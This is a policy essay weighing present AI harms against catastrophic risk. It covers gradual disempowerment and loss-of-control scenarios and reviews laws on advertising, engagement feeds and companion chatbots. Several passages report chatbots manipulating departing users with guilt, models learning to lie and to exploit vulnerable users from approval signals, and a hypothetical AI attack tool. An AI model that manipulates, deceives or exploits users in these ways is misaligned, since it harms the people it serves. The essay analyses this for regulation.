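| 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 200 | 1,500 |

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the security rule saves more healthy years than the reward rule. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the reward rule saves more than seven times as many as the security rule. The rules tie at about 1 in 13,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. The ranking also depends on how well each rule works. If the security rule cut the chance of disaster by only a quarter, it would save 1,000 healthy years at 1 in 10,000, fewer than the reward rule.

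If the disaster caused extinction, killing all 8 billion people, the comparison would favour the security rule at any annual chance above about 1 in 100 million. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even an estimate a thousand times smaller would settle the comparison, which is a good reason to be wary of the method. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks are scarce and unreliable, so the 5% is closer to a judgement than a measurement. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a lower estimate would also strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change instead.

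*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both present harms and possible catastrophes. A legislature can pass rules to address both if each rule's benefits justify its burdens. Ranking the two risks matters only where the rules compete for something scarce, such as committee time or inspectors.

### What expected value leaves out

If a regulator waits a year for better evidence, the assistant's reward harms another 15,000 people, but the regulator can learn a lot from the year's data. The disaster almost certainly won't happen during that year, so the regulator will learn almost nothing about how likely it is. Someone who thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 would need about 700 years without a disaster before the odds moved to 2 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Evidence about rare disasters therefore has to come from tests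 and near misses, like the simulated attacks and break-ins of 2026.

Waiting is more dangerous when the harm can't be undone. A regulator who is too lenient with the assistant can tighten the rule next year, but nobody could correct a mistake that ended in extinction or a lasting loss of control over AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows, so that legislators need not agree on a forecast first. They don't estimate how much worse being unprepared would be, and the harm of preparing too early depends on the kind of preparation. A legislature can easily repeal a reporting duty, but a licensing system may give companies and officials an interest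 in keeping it.

Expected value also doesn't account for who suffers. If a legislature gave double weight to people who are already badly off, and most of the assistant's victims were badly off, the reward rule would be worth 3,000 healthy years and beat the security rule at 1 in 10,000. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, observe that some disagreements about AI are moral ones of this sort, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations. Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" team, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). But a catastrophe would also be unfair, since most of its victims would have had no say in building the model and no share of the profits.

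### The statements of 2023

Mitchell was criticising the pause letter of March 2023. DAIR published the team's reply three days after the letter appeared. The team agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and the people affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and those traumatised by filtering chatbot outputs.

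The statement on extinction came two months later. Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability and proposed no law. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the world must also deal with immediate risks such as misinformation.

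Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, accepted that AI might become enormously powerful and argued that this was a reason not to control models. The argument, a reply to the licensing and safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, runs as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a computer maker can guarantee that nobody will use a computer for blackmail.
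2. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model away from the public and allow only a restricted service.
3. The few companies with the full model gain a great advantage over everyone else, and can use it to build better models faster.
4. Others will try to steal the model or take over the organisations that hold it, and the imbalance could end in violence or subjugation.

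Howard also applies the argument from irreversibility to regulation itself, since a law that entrenches a few companies may be impossible to undo. Howard instead proposes regulating high-risk uses, requiring disclosure, protecting sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and keeping powerful models open.

Later events have weakened parts of this argument. Howard claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Howard could count a test as a use, but then a rule on use would have to apply inside the developer's lab. Howard also wrote "We have time", citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. AISI, with much better information, could not predict what models would do to its own network within a year.

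The worry about power is stronger, and even supporters of central control concede part of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project led by the United States and admits that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that officials, politicians and lobbyists have their own incentives, so a central regulator may not do what its founders intended. But these points mainly concern licensing and restricted access, and they are weak objections to a duty to report accidents or disclose how a company trained its model. Howard supports disclosure, and also says that money and data already push AI towards a few large companies, so rejecting licences would not by itself keep power spread out.

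Other researchers reject the division between present and future harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone split "near-term" and "long-term" into four scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A harm can be at the near end of one scale and the far end of another. For example, today's systems could permanently change expectations about privacy.

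Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, look for rules that both camps can support without settling their dispute. They borrow from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not on why, and credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Both camps might support a law against AI disinformation, for instance, one to protect voters now and the other because a society that cannot agree on facts will handle later dangers badly. Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, or end up as a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that requires nothing of anyone.

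### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophic AI risks distracts people from immediate harms, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read nothing. Each of the other groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every group.

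Reading about AI catastrophes made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. It did not reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as expected if catastrophes distract from those harms, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the June experiment, which had 4,800 participants, reading about catastrophes raised the rating by 0.11 points, which was also not significant. The June participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

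Reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage. People can also rate every risk as worrying, but a legislature has limited time to address them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but considers the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from immediate problems, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophes.

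A direct test would compare hearings, budgets and staff before and after the 2023 statements, but a shift in attention might have another cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's release increased investment in AI, which then increased fear of it, rather than fear increasing investment.

Campaigners may also gain little by neglecting present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as job losses and mental health problems. They write that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns.

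### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, and markets already unstable from AI manipulation crash. Years of deepfakes have taught people to distrust one another, so they cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present AI harms could make other threats to humanity worse.

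One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of human control that requires neither a shock nor a rebellious AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did this work, much of that dependence would disappear. The paper compares the result to oil-rich states, which can listen less to their citizens because they do not rely on taxing them.

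Competition drives the change because companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't, and the winners use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In culture, AI that optimises for engagement could find and exploit people's weaknesses faster than existing recommendation systems do. Some remedies would only move the problem. For example, if the state supported everyone who lost a job to AI, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

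### Testing the link to long-term risk

If these accounts are right, commercial incentives create long-term risk as well as present harm. Some evidence suggests that people already hand judgement over to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real chatbot conversations for their potential to disempower the user. It found this potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but the risk was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Actual disempowerment was less common. These figures fit the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than the economic part, because programmers could lose their jobs even if they stayed in full control of every conversation.

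Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America bargained over AI and went on strike. Governments also differ, so the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let states stop unrest before it spreads. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence on AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

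Even if the argument holds, an AI company's business model explains only part of the risk. Employers replace staff with AI to cut costs, whether the developer sells subscriptions or advertising. Governments also adopt AI to keep up with rival states, which is not a commercial motive. A rule against engagement optimisation would mainly affect the cultural route. Controlling dangerous models would not be enough either, because every model involved could work as its developer intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that most of the work would have to come later, in managing how society uses AI and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs.

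The link also adds little to the invented comparison if the disaster would kill a million people. If the reward rule reduced the 1 in 10,000 chance of that disaster by 1%, it would save 40 healthy years annually on top of the 1,500 it saves directly. If the disaster were extinction, the same reduction would save 320,000 healthy years annually. Nobody has measured this reduction or shown that it is above zero.

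Kulveit and colleagues propose some useful measurements, including AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Regulators could track these figures from year to year, so they would learn more by waiting for evidence if the loss of control were gradual than if it were sudden. But if the theory is right, people would lose the power to act on the figures as the figures rose.

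## Rules on how companies earn money

Legislators have tried to change the business models that cause present harm by banning some targeted advertising, taxing advertising revenue and restricting feeds that optimise for engagement. Others propose banning paid influence over a chatbot's answers, or giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users. Most existing rules were a response to social media and fit chatbots unevenly. A useful way to judge each rule is to ask what a company would do the day after it took effect.

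### Banning targeted advertising to minors

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. The ban applies when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. The platform doesn't have to collect extra data to find out, so one that never asks about age is less likely to be covered by the ban.

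The European Commission now proposes to extend the ban to every business that sells to consumers, with the same two conditions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that these conditions make the ban narrower than the headlines suggest. Companies also object because, according to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an age rating or marketing built on characters that children like could count as knowledge, so a company might have to protect minors whom it cannot identify.

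A company that obeyed a ban on profiling minors for advertising could still match advertisements to what a minor was reading. A chatbot company hardly needs profiles, because users tell the chatbot what they want. A 15-year-old who asked about acne could see an advertisement for skin cream, unless a court decided that reading the question was itself profiling. The company would also still earn more from longer conversations.

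### Taxing advertising

A tax makes advertising less profitable without forbidding it. Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. It covered companies with more than $100 million in worldwide annual revenue and taxed their Maryland advertising at 2.5% to 10%, with higher rates for companies with more worldwide revenue, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). Two companies that each sold $50 million of advertising in Maryland could owe different amounts, $1.25 million for one and $5 million for the other, because of their worldwide revenue.

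Maryland expected its digital advertising tax to raise about $250 million a year. In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled the tax unlawful, partly because the rate depended on revenue from outside the state. A federal law also stops states from taxing online commerce when they leave similar offline business untaxed, and the court saw little difference between digital advertisements and billboards. Avalara's *Maryland digital ad tax struck down* (2026) reports that the state had collected about $535.5 million by July and had spent none of it because of the lawsuits. Maryland has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). Illinois and Utah have passed their own advertising taxes, which start in 2027.

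Even a tax that survived in court might not change how a chatbot behaves. Suppose each extra reply earns a company 1 cent in advertising and costs 0.3 cents in computing. A 10% tax on that revenue cuts the profit from 0.7 cents to 0.6, so the company still gains by keeping the user talking. Only a tax above 70% would make the extra reply unprofitable.

The company may also pass the tax on to its customers. Maryland tried to stop companies from listing the tax as a surcharge on customers' bills, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Maryland Digital Advertising Tax Struck Down* (2026). A tax is more likely to affect the choice between advertising and subscriptions, since a company chooses by comparing their total earnings.

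### Are users better off with subscriptions?

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) gives the main economic argument for pushing companies towards subscriptions. In its model, a firm sells one product, and a platform shows users entertainment along with the firm's advertisements. The product suits only some users, and each advertisement gives a user a hint, sometimes wrong, about whether the product suits them. Sophisticated users know how often an advertisement makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate it.

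In a hypothetical example, the product suits 20% of users, and its advertisement appeals to 80% of those users and 30% of the rest. A sophisticated user who likes the advertisement puts the chance that the product suits them at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. A naive user who likes it, but thinks it appeals to only 5% of unsuited people, puts the chance at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 80%, and is too willing to buy.

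The platform earns most by showing so many advertisements that sophisticated users stay away, unless naive users' beliefs are close to correct. Naive users then buy too much and end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Sophisticated users lose too, because the extra demand lets the firm charge everyone a higher price. Both groups do better when the platform charges a subscription fee.

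The result is even worse if the platform can give naive users a plan full of advertisements and charge sophisticated users a fee. ChatGPT's plans look similar, with advertisements only on the two cheapest, though nobody has shown that the people on those plans are the naive users. Competition does not solve the problem in the model, because people who have seen different advertisements come to regard identical products as different, which lets rival firms keep their prices up.

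Acemoglu and colleagues show in a model that a tax on advertising revenue can make consumers better off. A total ban would go too far because ads also help people find products that suit them. But in the model, each person spends a fixed amount of time on the platform, so the only harm comes from bad purchases. The result therefore supports a tax more as a way to protect people's money than as a way to stop chatbots from keeping users too long.

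Evidence from Facebook is more favorable to advertising. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most advertisements for some users and, for others, replaced their advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own control group.

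Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased time on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks, so people don't seem to mind them much. Swapping the advertisements reduced active time by 13% in the long run. Neither change affected how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. In simulations of other business models, a subscription-only Facebook earned no more than the one funded by advertising, and it left users worse off because fees put off far more people than advertisements do.

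The simulations hold the quality of content constant, so they leave out any tendency of advertising to reward worse content. The experiment also did not measure whether people bought things that suited them, although the loss in Acemoglu and colleagues' model comes from purchases that do not. The 13% fall is the most useful result for judging a ban on targeting. Such a ban might reduce use a little by making advertisements less interesting, without changing what the company optimises for. A browser extension cannot test how Facebook would respond to a real ban, and the company might show more advertisements.

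### Limiting optimisation for engagement

New York and California regulate engagement more directly by restricting "addictive feeds", which choose and order other users' posts based on what the platform knows about the viewer. New York's definition leaves out search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user chose to follow.

| Law | Protects | Trigger | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
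| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | Users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds, and the platform meets a size test | No addictive feed, and no notifications about it from midnight to 6 a.m., without a parent's consent | 25 January 2027 |
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | The platform knows that the user is a minor; from 2027, it cannot reasonably determine that the user is an adult | No addictive feed without a parent's consent | Courts have let the feed rules proceed since September 2025 |
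| California AB 1709 | Under-16s | Addictive feeds or autoplay are a significant part of the service | No addictive features | Signed 10 September 2026 |

Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act* describe New York's size test differently. In Hunton's account, the rules exempt a platform with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors. In Mondaq's, they cover a platform that reaches either number. Both accounts include platforms used mainly by minors.

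The simplest way to comply is to show minors posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. New York also bars platforms from withdrawing services or raising prices when a parent refuses consent. California's AB 1709 allows larger penalties, up to $50,000 for each minor affected by a knowing violation, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Covered Platform Age Restrictions and Establishes e-Safety Advisory Commission* (2026). Technology companies have challenged such laws as limits on free speech, but in August 2026 a judge refused to block SB 976, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*.

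A company could also try to avoid New York's trigger. Suppose users spend 100 minutes a week on a platform, 22 of them on the feed. If the company adds a chatbot that they use for another 15 minutes, the feed's share falls from 22% to about 19%, below the threshold, even though they spend just as long on the feed.

The chatbot itself would probably fall outside the feed law, because that law covers media that users make or share, and a model writes the chatbot's replies. Separate laws on companion chatbots might apply. A true chatbot equivalent of the feed laws would bar developers from rewarding a model for longer conversations or more frequent visits.

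### Paid influence and the duty of loyalty

Rules on paid influence usually begin with disclosure. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require providers of AI agents that shop for people to disclose when sellers pay them, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). Users could also choose whether to confirm all, some or none of the purchases. Disclosure alone may not achieve much, since labels made little difference in the experiment with sponsored e-books.

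The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests going further by banning paid influence over a chatbot's answers, requiring regular independent audits, and separating the staff who optimise advertising from those who align the model. A company might respond by moving the persuasion into the advertisement. In January 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that people might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. A rule that covered only a chatbot's ordinary answers would still let companies use chatbots to persuade people within labelled advertisements, so legislators would also need to decide what those chatbots may do.

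A duty of loyalty is broader. Lawyers and doctors may not use a client's trust or private information against the client, and some legal scholars would put a similar duty on companies that hold people's personal data. The duty would arise from the company's relationship with the user, so a company could not escape it by changing how it earns money. It could cover chatbot replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, both on Replika, which had no advertisements, and on Talkie, which did.

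A user's interests are hard to determine. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's thoughtful self wants to leave while the impulsive self keeps going. Loyalty presumably means serving the thoughtful self, but a court would see only a long session and a user who never objected. Companies would also ask users to consent to everything in the terms of service, so the duty would need minimum protections that users could not waive. Directors would still answer to shareholders who profit from long sessions. A broad duty lets judges address manipulative tactics that legislators did not foresee, but it leaves companies unsure what the law forbids.

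### Limits on age and time

China has gone furthest in limiting use directly. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts. An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week after the rule as before it, a rise they considered too small to matter. Their data did not identify minors, so heavy play could have fallen among children without showing in the results. The study did not test the stricter 2021 limit, which allowed minors to play for only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

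Since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out people under 16. In January 2026 the Australian government said that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies acted, but the count is weak evidence about time spent online or mental health, because one teenager may have several accounts and can open another with a false age.

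The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act combines both approaches. It would bar under-15s from holding independent accounts on social networks with risky functions, and limit accounts that guardians set up for 13- and 14-year-olds to one hour a day, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* (2026). These limits would not change how companies earn money from other users.

### The Digital Fairness Act

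The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

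Article 17 would require businesses to let adults switch off four kinds of feature:

- automatic play, or content with no regular stopping points
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for coming back at set times or more often
- features that simulate a personal relationship

Minors should not have these features at all. Legal 500 also reports an exemption for businesses that the proposed KIDS Act would cover. The act would apply to companion apps and general chatbots, so the final wording could decide whether adults who use them get the switch.

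Several members of the European Parliament object that the Commission leaves the features on until a user finds the setting to turn them off. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, called this a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Social Democrats want the features off until a user explicitly agrees to them. The objection has force because the people who most need the switch may be the least likely to look for it. One advantage of an off switch over a ban is that lonely adults who value a warm chatbot could keep it.

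The proposal would make enforcement easier. Any breach of its digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator would not have to show that the practice distorted an ordinary consumer's decisions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points to a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then treat a trick that keeps someone in a conversation much like a trick that makes them buy something.

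The proposal does little about advertising as a source of revenue. Its ban on profiling covers minors and sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising leaves it out.

### How companies could adapt

A company that replaced advertising with subscriptions would still want people to stay, because attached subscribers are more likely to renew. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the depth and length of the relationship as the measure that matters commercially for companion apps. Consumer spending per download of these apps rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025.

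Free access is also at risk. Fewer than 5% of companion app users pay for a subscription, according to research that Rijo cites, and Character.AI charges $9.99 a month. If 5% of users paid that price, monthly revenue would be about 50 cents per user. If the average user cost more than that to serve, a company without advertising would have to raise its price or restrict the free version. Larger firms face the same pressure. Before OpenAI began selling advertisements, internal documents reportedly projected that it would lose $14 billion in 2026.

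Companies can also replace a forbidden metric with a similar one. If a law forbade rewarding minutes of use, a developer could reward the number of days on which people return, and a chatbot that discourages people from leaving might score well on both. Rewarding satisfaction is also risky, because Williams and colleagues' models learned to lie from that kind of signal, and a rating collected at the end of a chat would miss the attachment that built up over weeks in Kirk's trial. Asking people a month later whether they are glad they spent the time would be better, though it is slower and misses people who have stopped using the chatbot.

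The Digital Fairness Act would forbid conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules. Such a clause might stop companies from replacing a banned practice with an obvious substitute, but to use it, a regulator would need to find out what a company actually optimises for.

### Auditing an optimisation target

A company's stated goal proves little, since staff can describe the same reward as "engagement" or "helpfulness". A regulator could check it in several steps:

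1. Require the company to list every signal it uses to train the model, approve updates and set staff bonuses.
2. Test the reward model, the program that scores replies during training. The regulator writes pairs of replies to a user who says goodbye, one that lets the user go and one that pleads, and sees which scores higher.
3. Examine past launch decisions for cases in which the company had to choose between engagement and something else.
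4. Test the finished product with simulated users, including vulnerable ones, since a model can learn to misbehave only with people it can exploit.
5. Have the company keep a randomly chosen group of users on a version trained without the suspect signal, and compare the groups after several months.

Launch decisions may be the best evidence of what a company optimises for. Suppose a company says it optimises for user satisfaction and hands over records of 200 product tests. In 160 of them, the version with longer conversations also had happier users, so those tests don't show which goal the company was pursuing. In the other 40, one version had longer conversations and the other had happier users. If the company launched the version with longer conversations in 34 of those 40, it was optimising for length in practice.

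Article 34 of the Digital Fairness Act would help with such an audit by letting a court or regulator demand evidence of how a practice works and affects consumers. A refusal could count against the company, though trade secrets would remain protected. A company could still avoid creating unfavorable records, for instance by not measuring satisfaction, so a regulator would also need the power to require particular measurements.

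### A dangerous tool sold honestly

Suppose the seller of the hypothetical attack tool charges a clear monthly fee, shows no advertisements, takes no commissions and lets customers cancel in one click. The seller would comply with every rule on advertising, feeds and paid influence, even though the tool broke into 60% of the networks its customers attacked.

A duty of loyalty to users could make matters worse when the user is an attacker. The victims have no relationship with the seller, and a model that refused to help would be acting against its user's wishes, so legislators would have to write an exception for harm to other people. Rules on revenue also would not apply when a developer keeps a dangerous model for its own use.

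Such rules could still affect attacks indirectly by changing the price. In the invented example, a ban on advertising that ended free access would prevent two-thirds of the attacks, but the remaining customers would carry out 600 successful attacks a year.

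## Rules on product design and use

A product-design rule can directly forbid manipulative replies to departing users, such as Replika's. A ban on advertising would not have stopped those replies, since the app showed no advertisements. American states have tried both product-design rules and use-based rules on tasks such as hiring. Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 states in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*.

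### What twelve state laws require

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

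All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require a reminder every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, while California and Oregon require one every three hours for minors and only an initial notice for adults. All twelve also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help, such as the 988 crisis line. Every state except New York and Rhode Island added extra rules to protect users under 18, typically covering sexual content, rewards for longer use, emotional manipulation and parental controls.

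The notices are cheap to provide but may do little for the people most at risk. A user can know that a chatbot is software and still believe it has feelings, especially if it claims to have them, as the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs often did.

Most of these laws have not taken effect, so there is little evidence yet of their impact. One of the biggest product changes so far came before any of them applied, when Character.AI banned users under 18 in October 2025 while families were suing it over teenagers' deaths. In *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, Sofi (2026) objects that the ban left the product unchanged for adults, who can also become dependent on it.

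Sofi prefers some of the mechanisms in a draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to step in when a user mentions suicide. It would also bar companies from training models on users' emotional conversations without separate consent. That last rule comes closest to addressing the problem Williams and colleagues found, in which a model learned from users' approval which of them it could exploit. The draft also contains controls on political content that American courts would probably strike down.

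### California's process and New York's list

California and New York have since passed stricter laws. California's SB 1119 mainly regulates how a company prepares its product. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill. New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, instead lists twelve features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to a minor (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026).

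| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties towards minors | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5 | Human-like and able to sustain a relationship | Prevent listed harms, such as feigned guilt when a user wants to leave | Measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" |
| California SB 1119 | Human-like, able to sustain a relationship and capable of meeting social needs | Assess risks before release, undergo audits, limit use to one hour at a time and two a day unless a parent changes the setting | Reasonable reduction of the risks identified |
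| New York S9051B | Any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, with some exceptions | Provide none of the twelve features | No banned output "at any point" in an interaction |

California's default settings for children also turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway on memory for those aged 16 and 17, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. New York's list of banned features includes flattery, claims to have feelings, opinions presented as the chatbot's own, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, promoting self-harm, encouraging secrecy and producing sexual content. The attorney general can add features to the list and seek up to $25,000 per violation.

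The two approaches treat rare mistakes differently. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day to minors in New York and flatters them in one of every 10,000 would produce 100 flattering replies a day. If a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day, though a court might well count differently. In California, the same company could point to its risk assessment and audit. But a company could complete all of California's paperwork and still release a chatbot that harms children.

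A legislature could avoid both problems by limiting the rate of bad replies. For example, it could require that fewer than one in 1,000 goodbyes get a reply meant to make the user feel guilty. A regulator could check this with De Freitas and colleagues' scripted test. If it sent 3,000 goodbyes and received no such reply, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. The simulated users in the script would have to include vulnerable people.

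### Connecticut and the word "capable"

Connecticut considered a test that no company could be sure its general chatbot would pass. An earlier version of the state's SB 5, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), would have barred companies from offering an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" any of several harmful interactions. These included encouraging self-harm, offering mental health services, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy.

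This wording put a capability test in a product law. The test depended on whether a chatbot could give a harmful reply, not on how often children received one, so a chatbot that flattered a child once in ten million replies could fail along with one that did so every day. A persistent tester can probably get most general chatbots to flatter someone.

DLA Piper concluded that the wording might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill in 2025 partly for that reason. The bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots could not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

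Connecticut's enacted law, *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), does not contain the capability test. It allows a company to offer a companion to minors if the company has taken measures that meet or exceed industry standards to prevent the listed harms. Some accounts, including Tobey and colleagues', still attribute the earlier wording to the law.

The list of harms also became more specific. It now includes feigned loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, closely matching the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded. It also includes telling a minor that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going, so the law regulates business models to a small extent.

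The enacted version has its own weaknesses. If the industry's standards are low, meeting them proves little. The ban on manipulative techniques covers those "intended to extend interaction", but a model can learn during training to plead with users to stay, even if no one at the company intended it. A separate ban on optimising engagement in disregard of the other rules may cover some of these cases. The law also exempts a company that supplies a model but does not alone decide how it reaches users, so the app maker is responsible even if the model's flattery came from the supplier's post-training.

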